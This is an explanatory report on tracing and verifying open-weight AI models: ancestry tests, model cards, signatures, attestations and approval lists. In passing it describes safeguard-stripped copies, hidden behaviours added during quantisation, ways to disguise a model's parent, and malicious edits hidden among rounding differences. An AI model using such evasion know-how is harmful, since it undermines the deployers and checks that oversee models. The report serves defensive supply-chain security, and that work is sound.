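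Most of the hand-labelled derivatives were on Civitai, and fewer than 200 were on Hugging Face. But *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's tests of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face, seven of which would undress a woman in response to a plain request. A count of specialised derivatives would therefore miss general-purpose tools that can do the same harm without containing a model of a particular person.

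### Why copies outlast their source

A compressed copy is a complete set of weights, so it still works after the original's maker or the hub deletes the repository it came from. An add-on is nearly as durable because it needs only the base model, which the developer usually keeps publishing.

Copies make a model harder to remove from a hub. Suppose a hub has a 50% chance of deleting any given repository and decides each case independently. A model with one repository has a 50% chance of remaining available, but if two other accounts have published copies, the chance that at least one of the three remains is 87.5%. 10a Labs describes a case in which a company commissioned a model with its safeguards removed and other accounts then published 73 repackaged versions of it, so removing the first release would have done little to limit access.

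Real deletions are not independent, though. Three accounts hold more than half of the copies, so a hub could remove thousands by closing those accounts. The second-largest copying account disappeared from Hugging Face after the 10a Labs researchers had collected their data, along with its 936 compressed models, which were 11% of the known compressed copies. The researchers argue that the models are still available in other people's copies. This is plausible, but they didn't trace how many of the 936 were.

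Lin and colleagues offer more direct evidence that models spread. They found that 33% of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face were also on at least one of five other platforms. Hugging Face could not remove those copies. The other two-thirds might not be on any of those platforms, but people who had already downloaded them could upload them again, and no hub can delete files from a private computer.

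Copying makes a blocklist harder to maintain because each compressed version has its own hash and needs its own entry. According to 10a Labs, uploads of models with safeguards removed to Hugging Face reached between 879 and 1,077 a month in early 2026, or about 30 a day. An allowlist would exclude all of them without anyone having to find them. But it would also exclude ordinary fine-tuned and quantised models until someone had established where each one came from. Close to 200 of these are uploaded a day for Qwen alone.

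## How can a deployer find out what a model was derived from?

A deployer can read what the uploader declared about a model's parent, or compare the model with possible parents and estimate the probability that it descends from one of them. Reading the declaration takes a few minutes, but its accuracy depends on the uploader's honesty and care. Comparing models takes more work and misses some kinds of descent.

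### What the uploader declares

On Hugging Face, a model card is mostly free text, but it starts with a block of structured entries that software can read, including a base-model field that names the parent. The uploader writes the whole card, and nothing ensures that it is accurate. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes the base-model field as optional and unverified, so an uploader can leave it blank, name the wrong parent by mistake or lie.

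Bin Adil and Aamir cite a 2025 study by Horwitz and colleagues, who found no documented parent for more than 60% of the models on the hub. Some of those models were presumably trained from scratch, but many do have a parent. Horwitz and colleagues had to inspect parts of their dataset by hand to fill in missing parents, and Hugging Face once asked volunteers to propose corrections one model at a time.

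Licence terms also change between parent and child models. In the family trees that Laufer and colleagues traced in 2025, licences shifted from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive ones, often in breach of the parent's licence. Model cards grew shorter and relied more on templates. A firm that reads only the card of the model it downloads may therefore believe it has rights that the original developer never granted.

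Some declarations are false. Cisco, a networking and security company, warns that people can fake the documentation on model hubs and remove or change important details. Bin Adil and Aamir recall that in 2024 a project called Llama3-V turned out to be largely a copy of another team's model. Outsiders discovered this only because someone with the right skills took the time to look.

Even a well-studied model from an honest publisher can have an incorrect model card. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that researchers often use to study training. The model's documentation says that the developers removed duplicate documents from the training data, but the test strongly indicated that the model was trained on the version that still contained them. A result this strong would occur by chance about 1 time in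 10⁶⁰. This error concerned the training data, not a parent model.

Developers rarely report doing anything to make their models easier to trace. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports and model cards for 16 prominent open-weight models and found no mention of any provenance technique. A developer may use one without reporting it.

The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* gives typical instructions for deployers. It tells staff to read the whole model card, treat a vague or missing card as a warning sign, identify the base model and verify where it came from. If they cannot trace a model's origin, it tells them not to proceed. Most models on the hub have no recorded parent, so this rule would exclude many harmless ones.

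### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program in a format that other programs can read. When somebody finds a flaw in one component, a company can search its records for every product that contains it. A bill of materials for a model serves the same purpose. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don’t have passports*, suggest that it could record:

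- the base models, any merges and the method of derivation
- the main datasets, and any models that generated training data or scored answers during training
- the licences
- the organisations that can still access or update the model after deployment

CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for software bills of materials, both have fields for AI models.

For the hospital's model in the earlier example, the bill would list the exact version of the base model and the discharge summaries used for fine-tuning. If researchers later found a hidden behaviour in that version, the hospital could learn within minutes that its model might be affected. With only free-text cards, somebody would have to read every card.

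A bill of materials is easier to search than a model card, but it is no more accurate. A program that fills in the bill by copying the hub's base-model field will also copy any errors in that field. A cryptographic signature can show who issued the bill, but not whether its contents are correct.

### Comparing two sets of weights

A deployer who has the files can directly test whether a model was derived from its declared parent. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, based on the order of the units inside a network. Each layer has thousands of units, and swapping two of them, along with their connections, leaves the model's output unchanged. Their order therefore depends on the random weights from which training began. Two models with separate random starts are unlikely to share an order, but a fine-tuned model normally keeps its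 parent's.

The test takes the same layer from both models and treats each unit as a list of its incoming weights. It then calculates the cosine similarity between every unit in the first model and every unit in the second, which is close to 1 when two lists rise and fall together and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Next, it pairs the units one to one to maximize their total similarity. If the models are related, each unit will usually pair with the unit at the same position in the other model.

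A rank correlation measures how closely the pairing follows that pattern:

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and d is the difference in position between the two units in a pair. With five units in matching order, every d is 0 and r is 1. If units 1 to 5 pair with units 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, the squared differences add up to 26 and r is −0.3. Five units would fall into matching order by chance once in 120 times, and for thousands of units the chance is negligible.

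Finally, the test converts r into a p-value, the probability that independently trained models would match at least this closely, and combines the p-values from all the layers.

Zhu and colleagues tried this test on 21 models with the same architecture as the 7-billion-weight Llama, which gave 210 pairs. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. Unrelated pairs produced p-values spread between 0 and 1, as the theory predicts. A deployer can therefore choose the false-alarm rate. For example, a cut-off of 0.01 wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs. The researchers also trained two nearly identical models on the same data from different random starts, and the test correctly classified them as independent despite the shared data.

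Someone can hide a model's parent from this version by shuffling the units after fine-tuning, so the researchers designed a second version. It matches the units twice, using two kinds of internal activity that a shuffle should affect in the same way, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It recognised related models even after the researchers had retrained individual layers from scratch, and it works between different architectures. Its false-alarm rate has no mathematical guarantee, but the results for 141 unrelated pairs looked as expected.

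Bin Adil and Aamir turned several published weight comparisons into a tool that an ordinary user can run. The tool reads samples from the same positions in each model, so it needs only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model and takes about two minutes. It compares these with samples from 37 base models and reports a match only when it estimates at least a 90% probability of descent. It labels results between 50% and 90% as unresolved.

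In testing, the tool identified the right parent for all 13 models whose publishers had documented the parents, and it raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. These samples are small, so the tool could still miss about one descendant in five and have a false alarm rate of nearly 3%.

A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing how unrelated models score. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain weight patterns in Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's. Bin Adil and Aamir write that people argued over the figure for days until somebody showed it beside the scores for unrelated pairs, which ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.7. The comparison made it look much more likely that Pangu Pro was derived from Qwen, but the group then withdrew its analysis, and no neutral party could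 rerun it.

### Testing a model through its answers

A firm that buys access to a model over the internet can send the model questions and compare the answers with those of a suspected parent, even though it cannot inspect the weights.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for whether a suspect model was derived from a candidate parent. The tester sends both models the same random fragments of text and counts how often they choose the same next token. The tester also measures how often the suspect agrees with control models that are not its parents. If the suspect agrees with the candidate parent significantly more often than with every control, the tester concludes that the suspect was derived from that parent.

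Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 60% of 1,000 fragments and with the closest control on 40%. Chance would almost never produce a 20-point gap. It could easily produce a 2-point gap, such as 42% against 40%, so the test would then produce no finding.

On more than 600 models, the largest with 4 billion weights, the test found 80% to 90% of true descendants, and 90% to 95% of its positive results were correct. Using more fragments caught more descendants but also picked up similarities unrelated to descent. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four random controls, the share of correct positives fell to 55% on one set of models and below 10% on the other, which included many specialist models. Two unrelated medical models may agree often because both are medical, and only a medical control would reveal that.

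Kuditipudi and colleagues test for descent using the order of the parent's training data. Language models retain recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones, and a descendant inherits this pattern. The tester measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each of the parent's training examples, then checks whether later examples tend to get higher probabilities. The effect is tiny, but it becomes clear over many examples. For all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models, the p-value was about one in 100 million or lower.

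If the developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model can show the pattern only by chance, so the tester knows the false-alarm rate in advance. The test requires the training order, which most developers do not publish, although they could run the test themselves or disclose the order for part of the data.

Newer methods don't need that information and reportedly get better results. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (2026) describes a test that detected every derivative of Qwen2.5-7B in its evaluation, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. Several earlier tests that use only a model's answers did poorly on the same task.

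A developer can also plant a recognisable pattern of answers in a model before releasing it. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) reports that one such method identified the marked model in all 57 combinations of model and condition, with no false alarms among unmarked models. In *From Bits to Beliefs*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) spread a mark across the answers to many ordinary yes-or-no questions, and the mark survived fine-tuning, quantisation and merging in three open-weight models. Planted marks may become the most reliable way to test a model behind a service, but they cannot help with models already released without them.

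### Further training, merging and distillation

Comparing weights usually reveals a model's parent even after ordinary fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues still recognised a descendant of Llama 2 after it had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on. However, *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) warns that extensive further training, or pruning that removes whole parts of a network, can change the weights enough to weaken such tests. Heavy training can also defeat tests that use only a model's answers, but the three fine-tuned models that best escaped Kuditipudi and colleagues' test had become much worse than their parent at predicting text.

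A tool can miss a model's parent if the network's shape has changed. SOLAR-10.7B was built from Mistral-7B by expanding it from 32 layers to 48. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool found no match because it compares models layer by layer. *FNF* (2026), which compares patterns of internal activity, correctly traced SOLAR to Mistral. A deployer who gets no match from one tool therefore cannot conclude that the model has no parent.

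The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) describes weight comparisons as typically weak on merged models, which have several parents, unless the method allows for merging. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool allows for it. A simple merge averages the parents' weights, so anyone who knows the parents can calculate how much each one contributed. The tool does this using about half a million sampled weights for each type of layer.

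For one three-parent merge with a published recipe of 36%, 34% and 30%, the tool estimated shares of 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. It still flagged the result as ambiguous, because two of the parents were very similar and the merging method had added noise. The tool also needs a list of candidate parents. If the true parent is missing from that list, the tool may spread the shares among more distant ancestors.

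Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. The student can pick up much of the teacher's behaviour but inherits none of its weights, so comparing weights cannot detect the connection. Comparing the two models' answers may reveal a resemblance without establishing its cause. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independently trained models with similar training data can behave more alike than a model and another derived from it.

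### Cisco's kit and its definition of related models

Disputes about distillation are partly about what "related" means. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled student as independent of its teacher because the two models were initialized separately at random. Cisco counts them as related in its Model Provenance Constitution, which tries to settle such questions before testing.

Under Cisco's definition, two models are related if one is a copy of the other, was trained further from its weights, was distilled from it, or was made from it by a mechanical change such as quantisation or merging. Any chain of these steps also counts. Sharing an architecture, vocabulary or training dataset does not make two models related. Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA have the same design, but a separate team trained OpenLLaMA from scratch, so they are unrelated. The 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions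 of Llama 2 are also unrelated.

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, compared more than 110 pairs of models and criticised earlier weight tests for failing to distinguish different-sized models in one series from unrelated models. Their own measure, which tracks how the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer, distinguished them much better. But under Cisco's definition, a test is right to treat models in one series as unrelated if they were trained separately. That narrower definition seems more useful for an allowlist, since a safety test of one model covers none of the other's weights.

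Cisco accepts three kinds of evidence that models are related: official documentation that names the parent and the method, direct verification of the files, or an authoritative outside analysis. Statistical similarity alone is not enough. Cisco treats unclear cases as unrelated because a false match could lead to a false accusation of copying. This default also suits an allowlist, which leaves out any model with no proven link to a recognised parent. It works poorly for a blocklist, because a company searching for descendants of a model with a known flaw would miss the unclear cases, which it most needs to examine.

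To check a model's origin, a deployer can use Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, a free program that compares two models or scans one against about 150 base models from more than 20 publishers. It takes five measures from the weights, two from the vocabulary and one from the description of the architecture. A weighted average of the first five gives an identity score between 0 and 1. Scores above 0.75 count as a high-confidence match and scores of 0.65 or below as no match.

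As an exception, the kit reports a "Confirmed Match" regardless of the weights if the architecture descriptions match closely enough. This seems inconsistent with Cisco's own rule that a shared architecture proves nothing, and the kit could in principle confirm a link between two models that different teams trained from scratch. A careful deployer would check the identity score as well as the verdict.

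Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports the kit's results on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, including difficult cases such as distilled models and independent reproductions. Accuracy was 96.4%, and the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false matches, was 0.963. Both figures fit only if the kit missed three related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair, which gives a detection rate of about 95% and a false-alarm rate of about 2%. Cisco also used a set of 111 pairs to decide how much weight to give each measure. If it was the same set, as seems likely, the kit will probably do somewhat worse on new models.

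Chang and colleagues, from Cisco and the company VAIL, later applied the kit to NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which NVIDIA built from Alibaba's Qwen weights. For each of 22 such models, they looked at the 15 most similar models in a catalogue of 184. Qwen models made up 20.9% of these neighbours, compared with 12.0% of the catalogue. Nemotron models built from Llama had no Qwen models among their neighbours. VAIL's separate behavioural test showed the same ordering.

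The parent's influence was therefore still detectable after NVIDIA had retrained and renamed the models. But the group averages would not settle a dispute about one model, because individual models built from Qwen had between 7% and 33% Qwen neighbours, and so did models that NVIDIA had trained from its own weights.

### Why a good test can produce many false matches

Benchmark error rates can mislead because pairs of related models are far more common in benchmarks than on a hub. In the larger of Nikolić and colleagues' two collections, 383 of the 531 models were derivatives, whereas only a small fraction of uploads to a hub descend from any particular model.

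Suppose 200 of 10,000 new uploads descend from a given base model, and a test detects 95% of descendants and wrongly flags 1% of the other models. It will correctly flag 190 models and miss ten. It will also flag 98 of the 9,800 unrelated models, so about a third of the 288 flagged models will be false matches.

The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. With the rates implied by Cisco's benchmark, the test would flag about 189 descendants and 175 unrelated models, so nearly half the matches would be false. The benchmark contained only one false match, so the real proportion could be much lower or higher. A stricter cut-off helps if the test separates related from unrelated models widely enough. Zhu and colleagues' related pairs had such small p-values that a deployer could require a p-value below one in a billion and still recognise all of them, provided nobody had disguised the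 models.

Checking a declared parent is much easier than searching a hub. Suppose the cards of 1,000 models all name the same base model, and 900 of the cards are correct. The test with 95% detection and 1% false alarms would confirm 855 of the true claims and only one of the 100 false ones, so a confirmation would be very strong evidence. A failure would be weaker evidence, because 45 of the 144 models that failed would have correct cards. An allowlist that refused every model that failed would exclude those 45 until somebody investigated.

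### What a confirmed parent leaves unknown

Researchers designed many of these tests to catch people who copy a model and hide its origin. Someone trying to get onto an allowlist instead wants to show descent from a recognised model, and the simplest way to do that is to start from the real weights. A perfect ancestry test would therefore confirm the parent of all four derivatives in the earlier example, including the stripped copy and the tampered one.

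A very high similarity score does not show that a model still behaves like its parent. In Bin Adil and Aamir's tests, a 4-bit copy of a Mistral model had a similarity of 0.998 to the original. A fine-tuned version of Llama 2 scored 0.9998 against its parent, and the tool misclassified it as a quantised copy. By this measure, fine-tuning had changed the Llama model less than compression had changed the Mistral model. Removing refusals may also take only small changes to the weights.

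A deployer can learn from a model's true ancestry which inherited flaws to look for, but not whether the model is safe. As Chang and colleagues point out, only separate testing can show whether a particular flaw was passed on.

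## What does a cryptographic signature on a model prove?

A valid signature on a model shows which identity signed its files and that the files have not changed since. A deployer can use the signature to check whether these are the exact files that the developer released. An ancestry test can't establish that, though it can link the tampered copy in the earlier example to its real parent. Neither check shows that the model is safe.

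### Hashes and keys

A hash is a short, fixed-length string that identifies a file's exact contents. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) lists the properties that make hash functions useful for security: it is very hard to find two files with the same hash, or to construct a file that produces a given hash. Someone swapping a model's weights without changing its SHA-256 hash would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ files, which no computer could do.

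A deployer who knows the correct hash can check a download by hashing it and comparing the two. The hard part is getting the correct hash. If a web page offers both the file and its hash, an attacker who takes over the page can replace both. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) points out that a hash on its own verifies a file's content but not who published it.

A digital signature also identifies the publisher. The publisher generates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and makes the public one available to everyone. Only someone with the private key can produce a signature, but anyone can use the public key to check it.

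RSA, an older method still in wide use, shows how this works with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the hash of a file is 4. The publisher raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and publishes the remainder, 16, as the signature. Anyone can then cube 16, divide by 33 and check that the remainder matches the file's hash, 4. If the file has changed, its hash will no longer be 4 and the check will fail. An attacker could easily work out this private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real RSA keys typically use numbers more than 600 digits long, which no publicly known method can factor in a reasonable time.

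### Signing a whole model

A model is usually a folder of files, with the weights split across several of them and others holding the configuration and the tokenizer, which breaks text into tokens. If a publisher signed each file separately, somebody could combine validly signed files from different versions. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, therefore published a format in June 2025 that covers the whole folder with one signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, which works as follows:

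1. The publisher's software hashes every file.
2. It writes each file's path and hash into a list, the manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest and distributes the signed manifest as a separate file beside the model.
4. The deployer's software checks the signature against the identity that the deployer expects.
5. It hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.

If any hash differs, verification fails. The signature sits in its own file, so the publisher doesn't have to alter the model, and the same method works for every file format. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, adds that software can hash many files in parallel. A deployer who needs only some of the files can check just those.

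Checking a large model still takes time. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing a model with 1.6 billion weights took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. At that rate, a model with 70 billion weights would take about 19 minutes. Hashing on graphics processors was up to 269 times faster, so a deployer could check a model every time it loads. A single check at download would miss later changes by an insider, and Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern who sabotaged models inside ByteDance.

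The fourth step is easy to get wrong. IBM tells users of its Granite models to confirm that a specific IBM email address signed the files. A deployer who checks only that the signature is valid would accept the tampered copy from the earlier example, because the account with the almost identical name can sign it under its own identity.

### Sigstore's temporary keys

A publisher who keeps the same private key for years has to protect it all that time, because anyone who steals it can sign as the publisher. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, avoids this by using a new key for each signature. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends the system as the default for signing models.

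The signer first logs in with an existing Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that links that identity to a temporary key. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature and the certificate in a public log from which nobody can remove entries without being noticed.

To verify the model later, the deployer's software checks that the signature matches the key and that the certificate links the key to the expected identity. It also checks that the log contains the record, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains. The certificate will have expired by then, but the log is evidence that the model was signed while the certificate was valid.

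The log also helps developers notice impersonation. The documentation for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the software that implements the OpenSSF format, advises signers to watch the log for signatures they did not make. This catches misuse only after it has happened, so someone who takes over a developer's login can still sign a model as that developer, and a deployer who downloads it before anyone notices will see a valid signature. Developers who use Sigstore therefore have to guard an account instead of a key, which most organisations have to do anyway.

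### What a valid signature leaves open

The anonymous account that published the stripped model could sign it. Verification would correctly succeed, because the files are exactly what the account meant to release. CoSAI states that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and the same must be true of its refusals.

A signature that covers both a model's weights and its model card shows that the signer issued them together, so nobody can later swap in a more flattering card without invalidating the signature. It doesn't show that the card is accurate, and it will still be valid if the card names the wrong parent model or exaggerates the safety tests.

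The deployer decides whether the signer deserves trust. Under what CoSAI calls the claimant model, publishers make signed claims and each deployer chooses whose claims to believe. If a claim proves false, the deployer can stop trusting that publisher. An anonymous publisher has little to lose from this, since it can open another account.

Relying on a signer's reputation can also be a mistake. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) cites the 2024 attack on xz-utils, a compression tool used across Linux systems. The attacker spent a long time winning the maintainer's trust, then put a back door into properly signed releases.

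A signature also protects less the later it is made. Google (2025) argues that signing a model during training and checking it at every later step protects users, assuming that nobody has compromised the training system. CoSAI notes that an insider could alter a model after training but before publication, and a signature made at publication would then cover the altered files. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA signs models just before it publishes them in its catalogue, NGC.

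The signer may not be the developer. NVIDIA illustrates its "Signed Models" badge with a page for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. Users verify models from the catalogue with NVIDIA's certificate, so a valid signature shows that NVIDIA released the files. To check directly that the Llama files match what Meta released, users would need a signature or hash from Meta.

### The gap for quantised models

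A developer's signature stops being useful once somebody changes the weights. CoSAI says that whoever fine-tunes, distils or quantises a model must sign the result. This seems reasonable for fine-tuning, since the new model may behave differently. Quantisation is more awkward because a volunteer who makes a 4-bit copy means it to be the same model, yet the developer's signature can't verify any of its weights.

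A signature from the volunteer would show only who made the copy. A dishonest volunteer could add a hidden behaviour during quantisation and still produce a valid signature. The only direct way to confirm that a copy is faithful is to quantise the original again in the same way and compare hashes.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether outsiders have enough information to do this. In August 2026, they took the 200 most-downloaded repositories on Hugging Face in GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers. Two contained no model weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. For each one, they read the technical data at the start of a representative file, searched the model card, and checked whether the original weights and any calibration data were available. (Calibration data tell the quantising software which weights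 matter most.)

None of the 198 repositories recorded everything needed to repeat the quantisation. On a generous reading, the original weights and calibration data were obtainable for 148 of them (75%). None recorded the settings used to build the quantising software, and GGUF has no field for them. Only 19 model cards stated which release of the software the publisher had used.

Those settings matter because computers round numbers at different points in a calculation. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and calculates 1.2 × 1.2 − 1.4. If it rounds the product to 1.4 first, the answer is 0. If it rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.04. Some processors round the product first by default and others round only at the end, so two honest volunteers can get slightly different files from the same weights. In one 4-bit model, the difference affected about 0.2% of the weights. A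 mismatch therefore doesn't prove tampering, and a small malicious edit could go unnoticed among the rounding differences.

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight quantised files from four repositories with unusually good records. Using only what the publisher had disclosed, they reproduced one. After they supplied two missing details, the rounding setting and the precision used for each part of the model, they reproduced seven exactly on the type of processor found in most PCs and five on the type found in recent Apple computers. No configuration they tried matched the eighth file, which came from an older software release.

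The result of 0 out of 198 measures what publishers write down. Liu and Tsai didn't find that anybody had tampered with these copies, and a person willing to guess the missing settings could reproduce at least three of them. The successful reproductions came from one publisher's versions of a few model families, so the approach may work less well elsewhere.

Much of the gap looks fixable. One setting made the outputs identical across the tested machines for most types of quantisation, with no measurable loss of quality in the one small model tested. That setting was still not the default in September 2026. Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantises a model should sign a record of the original's hash, the recipe, the calibration data and the software settings. Independent parties could then repeat the work and publish whether their results match. The calibration data have to come from the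 publisher, because recalculating them gave slightly different numbers and changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights.

Even a perfect reproduction would not detect the attack described earlier, in which a model behaves normally until someone quantises it, because everyone who repeats the quantisation gets the same malicious file. A developer can avoid part of the problem by releasing and signing its own quantised versions, which would at least make the developer answerable for them.

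### Files outside the signature

A signature protects only the files in its manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, August 2026) showed that changes to files outside the verified weights can alter what users receive. Publishers should therefore sign every file they ship with a model, and deployers should reject any file the signature does not cover.

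### How many models have signatures

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC since March 2025 and describes itself as the first major model hub to do so. IBM signs all versions of its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face. Both are large companies with security teams, and the share of models signed across whole hubs is much lower.

In *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) compared Hugging Face with three sites that distribute ordinary software. On Hugging Face they counted signatures on commits, which are recorded changes to a repository. Of 2.02 million commits in 2023, about 1,240 were signed, and only 296, or roughly one commit in 6,800, had valid signatures.

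| Site | What it distributes | Signed in 2023 | Valid share of signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Java software | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Packaged applications | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Python software | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | AI models | 0.06% | 23.9% |

In an earlier count, *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. Both counts predate the OpenSSF format, and a signed commit covers one change, not the whole model. There doesn't seem to be a newer count for the whole hub. The share has probably risen since, but it would have to reach half before a deployer could require signatures without excluding most of the models on Hugging Face.

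An invalid signature is usually a sign of poor key management. On Maven Central and PyPI, more than 99% of the failures in 2023 involved keys that were expired, missing or otherwise faulty. Schorlemmer and colleagues could not establish the causes of failures on Hugging Face because the site doesn't publish its users' keys.

Maven Central is the only one of the four that requires signatures, which almost certainly explains its lead. Docker Hub doesn't require them, but its dedicated tool handles most of the signing process, and the researchers found no faulty signatures there. They also found no increase in signing after well-publicised attacks or new government guidance. If models follow the same pattern, a hub that wants signatures will have to require them and supply a tool that makes mistakes difficult.

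OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype at Kaggle, a hub owned by Google, that signs each model automatically as its author uploads it, using the author's Kaggle identity. This would spare small publishers most of the work of signing. It would also require users to trust the hub more, because the hub confirms the uploader's identity and handles the files before signing them. A user could detect changes made after the upload, but probably not changes that a compromised hub made during it.

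### Why copies make signatures more useful

A firm that downloads a model directly from a well-run hub already gets much of the protection a signature would provide, because hubs make publishers log in and control who can change a repository.

Kalu and Davis reply that these protections apply only at the hub. Many organisations get software through a mirror (a copy of the hub run by someone else) or a company server that stores earlier downloads. Others carry files on a portable drive into a network with no internet connection. Each step adds a party that could alter the files, by accident or on purpose, and the hub's login system can't detect such changes. A signature is distributed with the model, so the final deployer can check the files against the publisher's identity without trusting anyone in between.

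They consider signing optional when two parties who know each other exchange files directly, and important once mirrors or company servers are involved. They base this on how distribution works and don't measure how often mirrors alter models. The argument still fits open-weight models well, because anyone can host the weights and people have reason to keep local copies of large files.

McCann observes that Sigstore's log records who signed a file but not which site distributed it. So a company that wants staff to use only models from its own reviewed collection can't enforce that with the original publisher's signature, because the same model from any other site would also pass. The company would have to add its own signature when it approves a model.

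### Attestations

An attestation is a signed statement about a model. CoSAI distinguishes three kinds. An integrity attestation states that a model has a particular hash, which is essentially what an ordinary model signature does. A provenance attestation describes how the model was made and from what. A property attestation states that the model has some characteristic, such as a test score.

Property attestations could connect a model's identity to evidence about its safety. Suppose an independent laboratory runs refusal tests on the hospital's fine-tuned model and signs a statement containing the model's hash, the tests, the date and the results. A deployer who trusts the laboratory can then confirm that the laboratory tested these exact files. The hospital can't alter the results or attach them to a later, untested version.

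The hospital could add a provenance attestation that names the base model's hash and the discharge summaries used for fine-tuning. A deployer could compare that claim with the result of an ancestry test. Software developers already use two systems for such records. SLSA is a set of security guidelines under which attestations record where a program was built and from what source, and in-toto checks that an authorised party carried out each step. Sigstore has a separate project that produces SLSA records for models.

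The deployer still has to trust whoever makes the statement. A careless laboratory can sign a misleading result, and the signature will still verify. But the laboratory can't plausibly deny having issued it, so deployers who discover the error know whose other results to doubt. Even an honest result covers only what the laboratory tested, so it could easily miss a hidden behaviour.

Most of this was still only planned for models when CoSAI wrote about it in September 2025. CoSAI described three levels of maturity: signing the files, linking signatures along a model's lineage, and adding detailed attestations that software can check against a deployer's rules. The OpenSSF tool released the following month recorded only file paths and hashes, with model card information left for later. A chain of attestations would also be incomplete wherever an earlier developer had not supplied one.

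Like any safety evaluation, an attestation applies to one set of files, so the volunteer's 4-bit copy would need its own attestation. The anonymous account could truthfully attest that its stripped model refuses nothing. A deployer could use that statement to reject the model, but the account doesn't have to make it.

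## How do organisations enforce a list of approved models?

A signature or attestation protects an organisation only if something stops staff from running models that lack one. The organisation needs a review process to decide which models go on the list, and technical controls to block the rest.

Most large organisations say they have a list of approved models. JFrog (2026), which sells tools for storing and scanning software components, commissioned a survey of 1,508 IT professionals at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Of these, 55% reported an automated list, 41% reported one that staff maintain by hand, and 3% said anyone could use any model. Only 19% said their employer mainly ran open models downloaded from sites such as Hugging Face, while 43% said it mainly bought access to commercial models over the internet, so many of these lists may contain few open-weight models.

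### From request to approval

Suppose a team at a second hospital wants to use the discharge-summary model from the earlier example, which the first hospital has published on a hub. The team first submits a request. For example, according to Meta's *Download machine learning models*, researchers on Meta's platform who want an unlisted model from Hugging Face open a support ticket that links to the model and describes the planned use.

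The reviewers then check the publisher and the licence. The University of Oxford tells staff to look for a verified account with a consistent history and to confirm that the linked website matches the account. Reviewers also check whether the licence permits the intended use, including hosting or further fine-tuning. For a derivative, they should also read the base model's licence. On Anaconda's model platform, an administrator must accept any third-party licence terms before staff can use the model.

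The next step is to check the files. Oxford prefers safetensors, a format that stores weights without any program code, because some older formats can run hidden code when loaded. Reviewers scan every file and first run the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no real passwords, sensitive data or access to internal systems. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American government research centre, tells staff to treat a model download like a software installation, and to stop and ask their security officer if they are unsure.

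Oxford also requires a defined set of behavioural tests, including jailbreaks and attempts to extract sensitive data, and tells staff to save the prompts and results. For the discharge-summary model, the reviewers should include the base model's refusal tests and check whether the model reveals anything about the first hospital's patients.

If the model passes, the reviewers record its exact revision, its owner, the approved use and the next review date. Oxford forbids production systems from simply loading the "latest" version, because an update can change how a model behaves. Its checklist ends with three questions:

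1. Can you trace where the model came from and what it was trained on?
2. Has it behaved acceptably in realistic tests, including hostile ones?
3. Does it have a named owner, a documented version and a review date?

A "no" to any of them pauses the approval.

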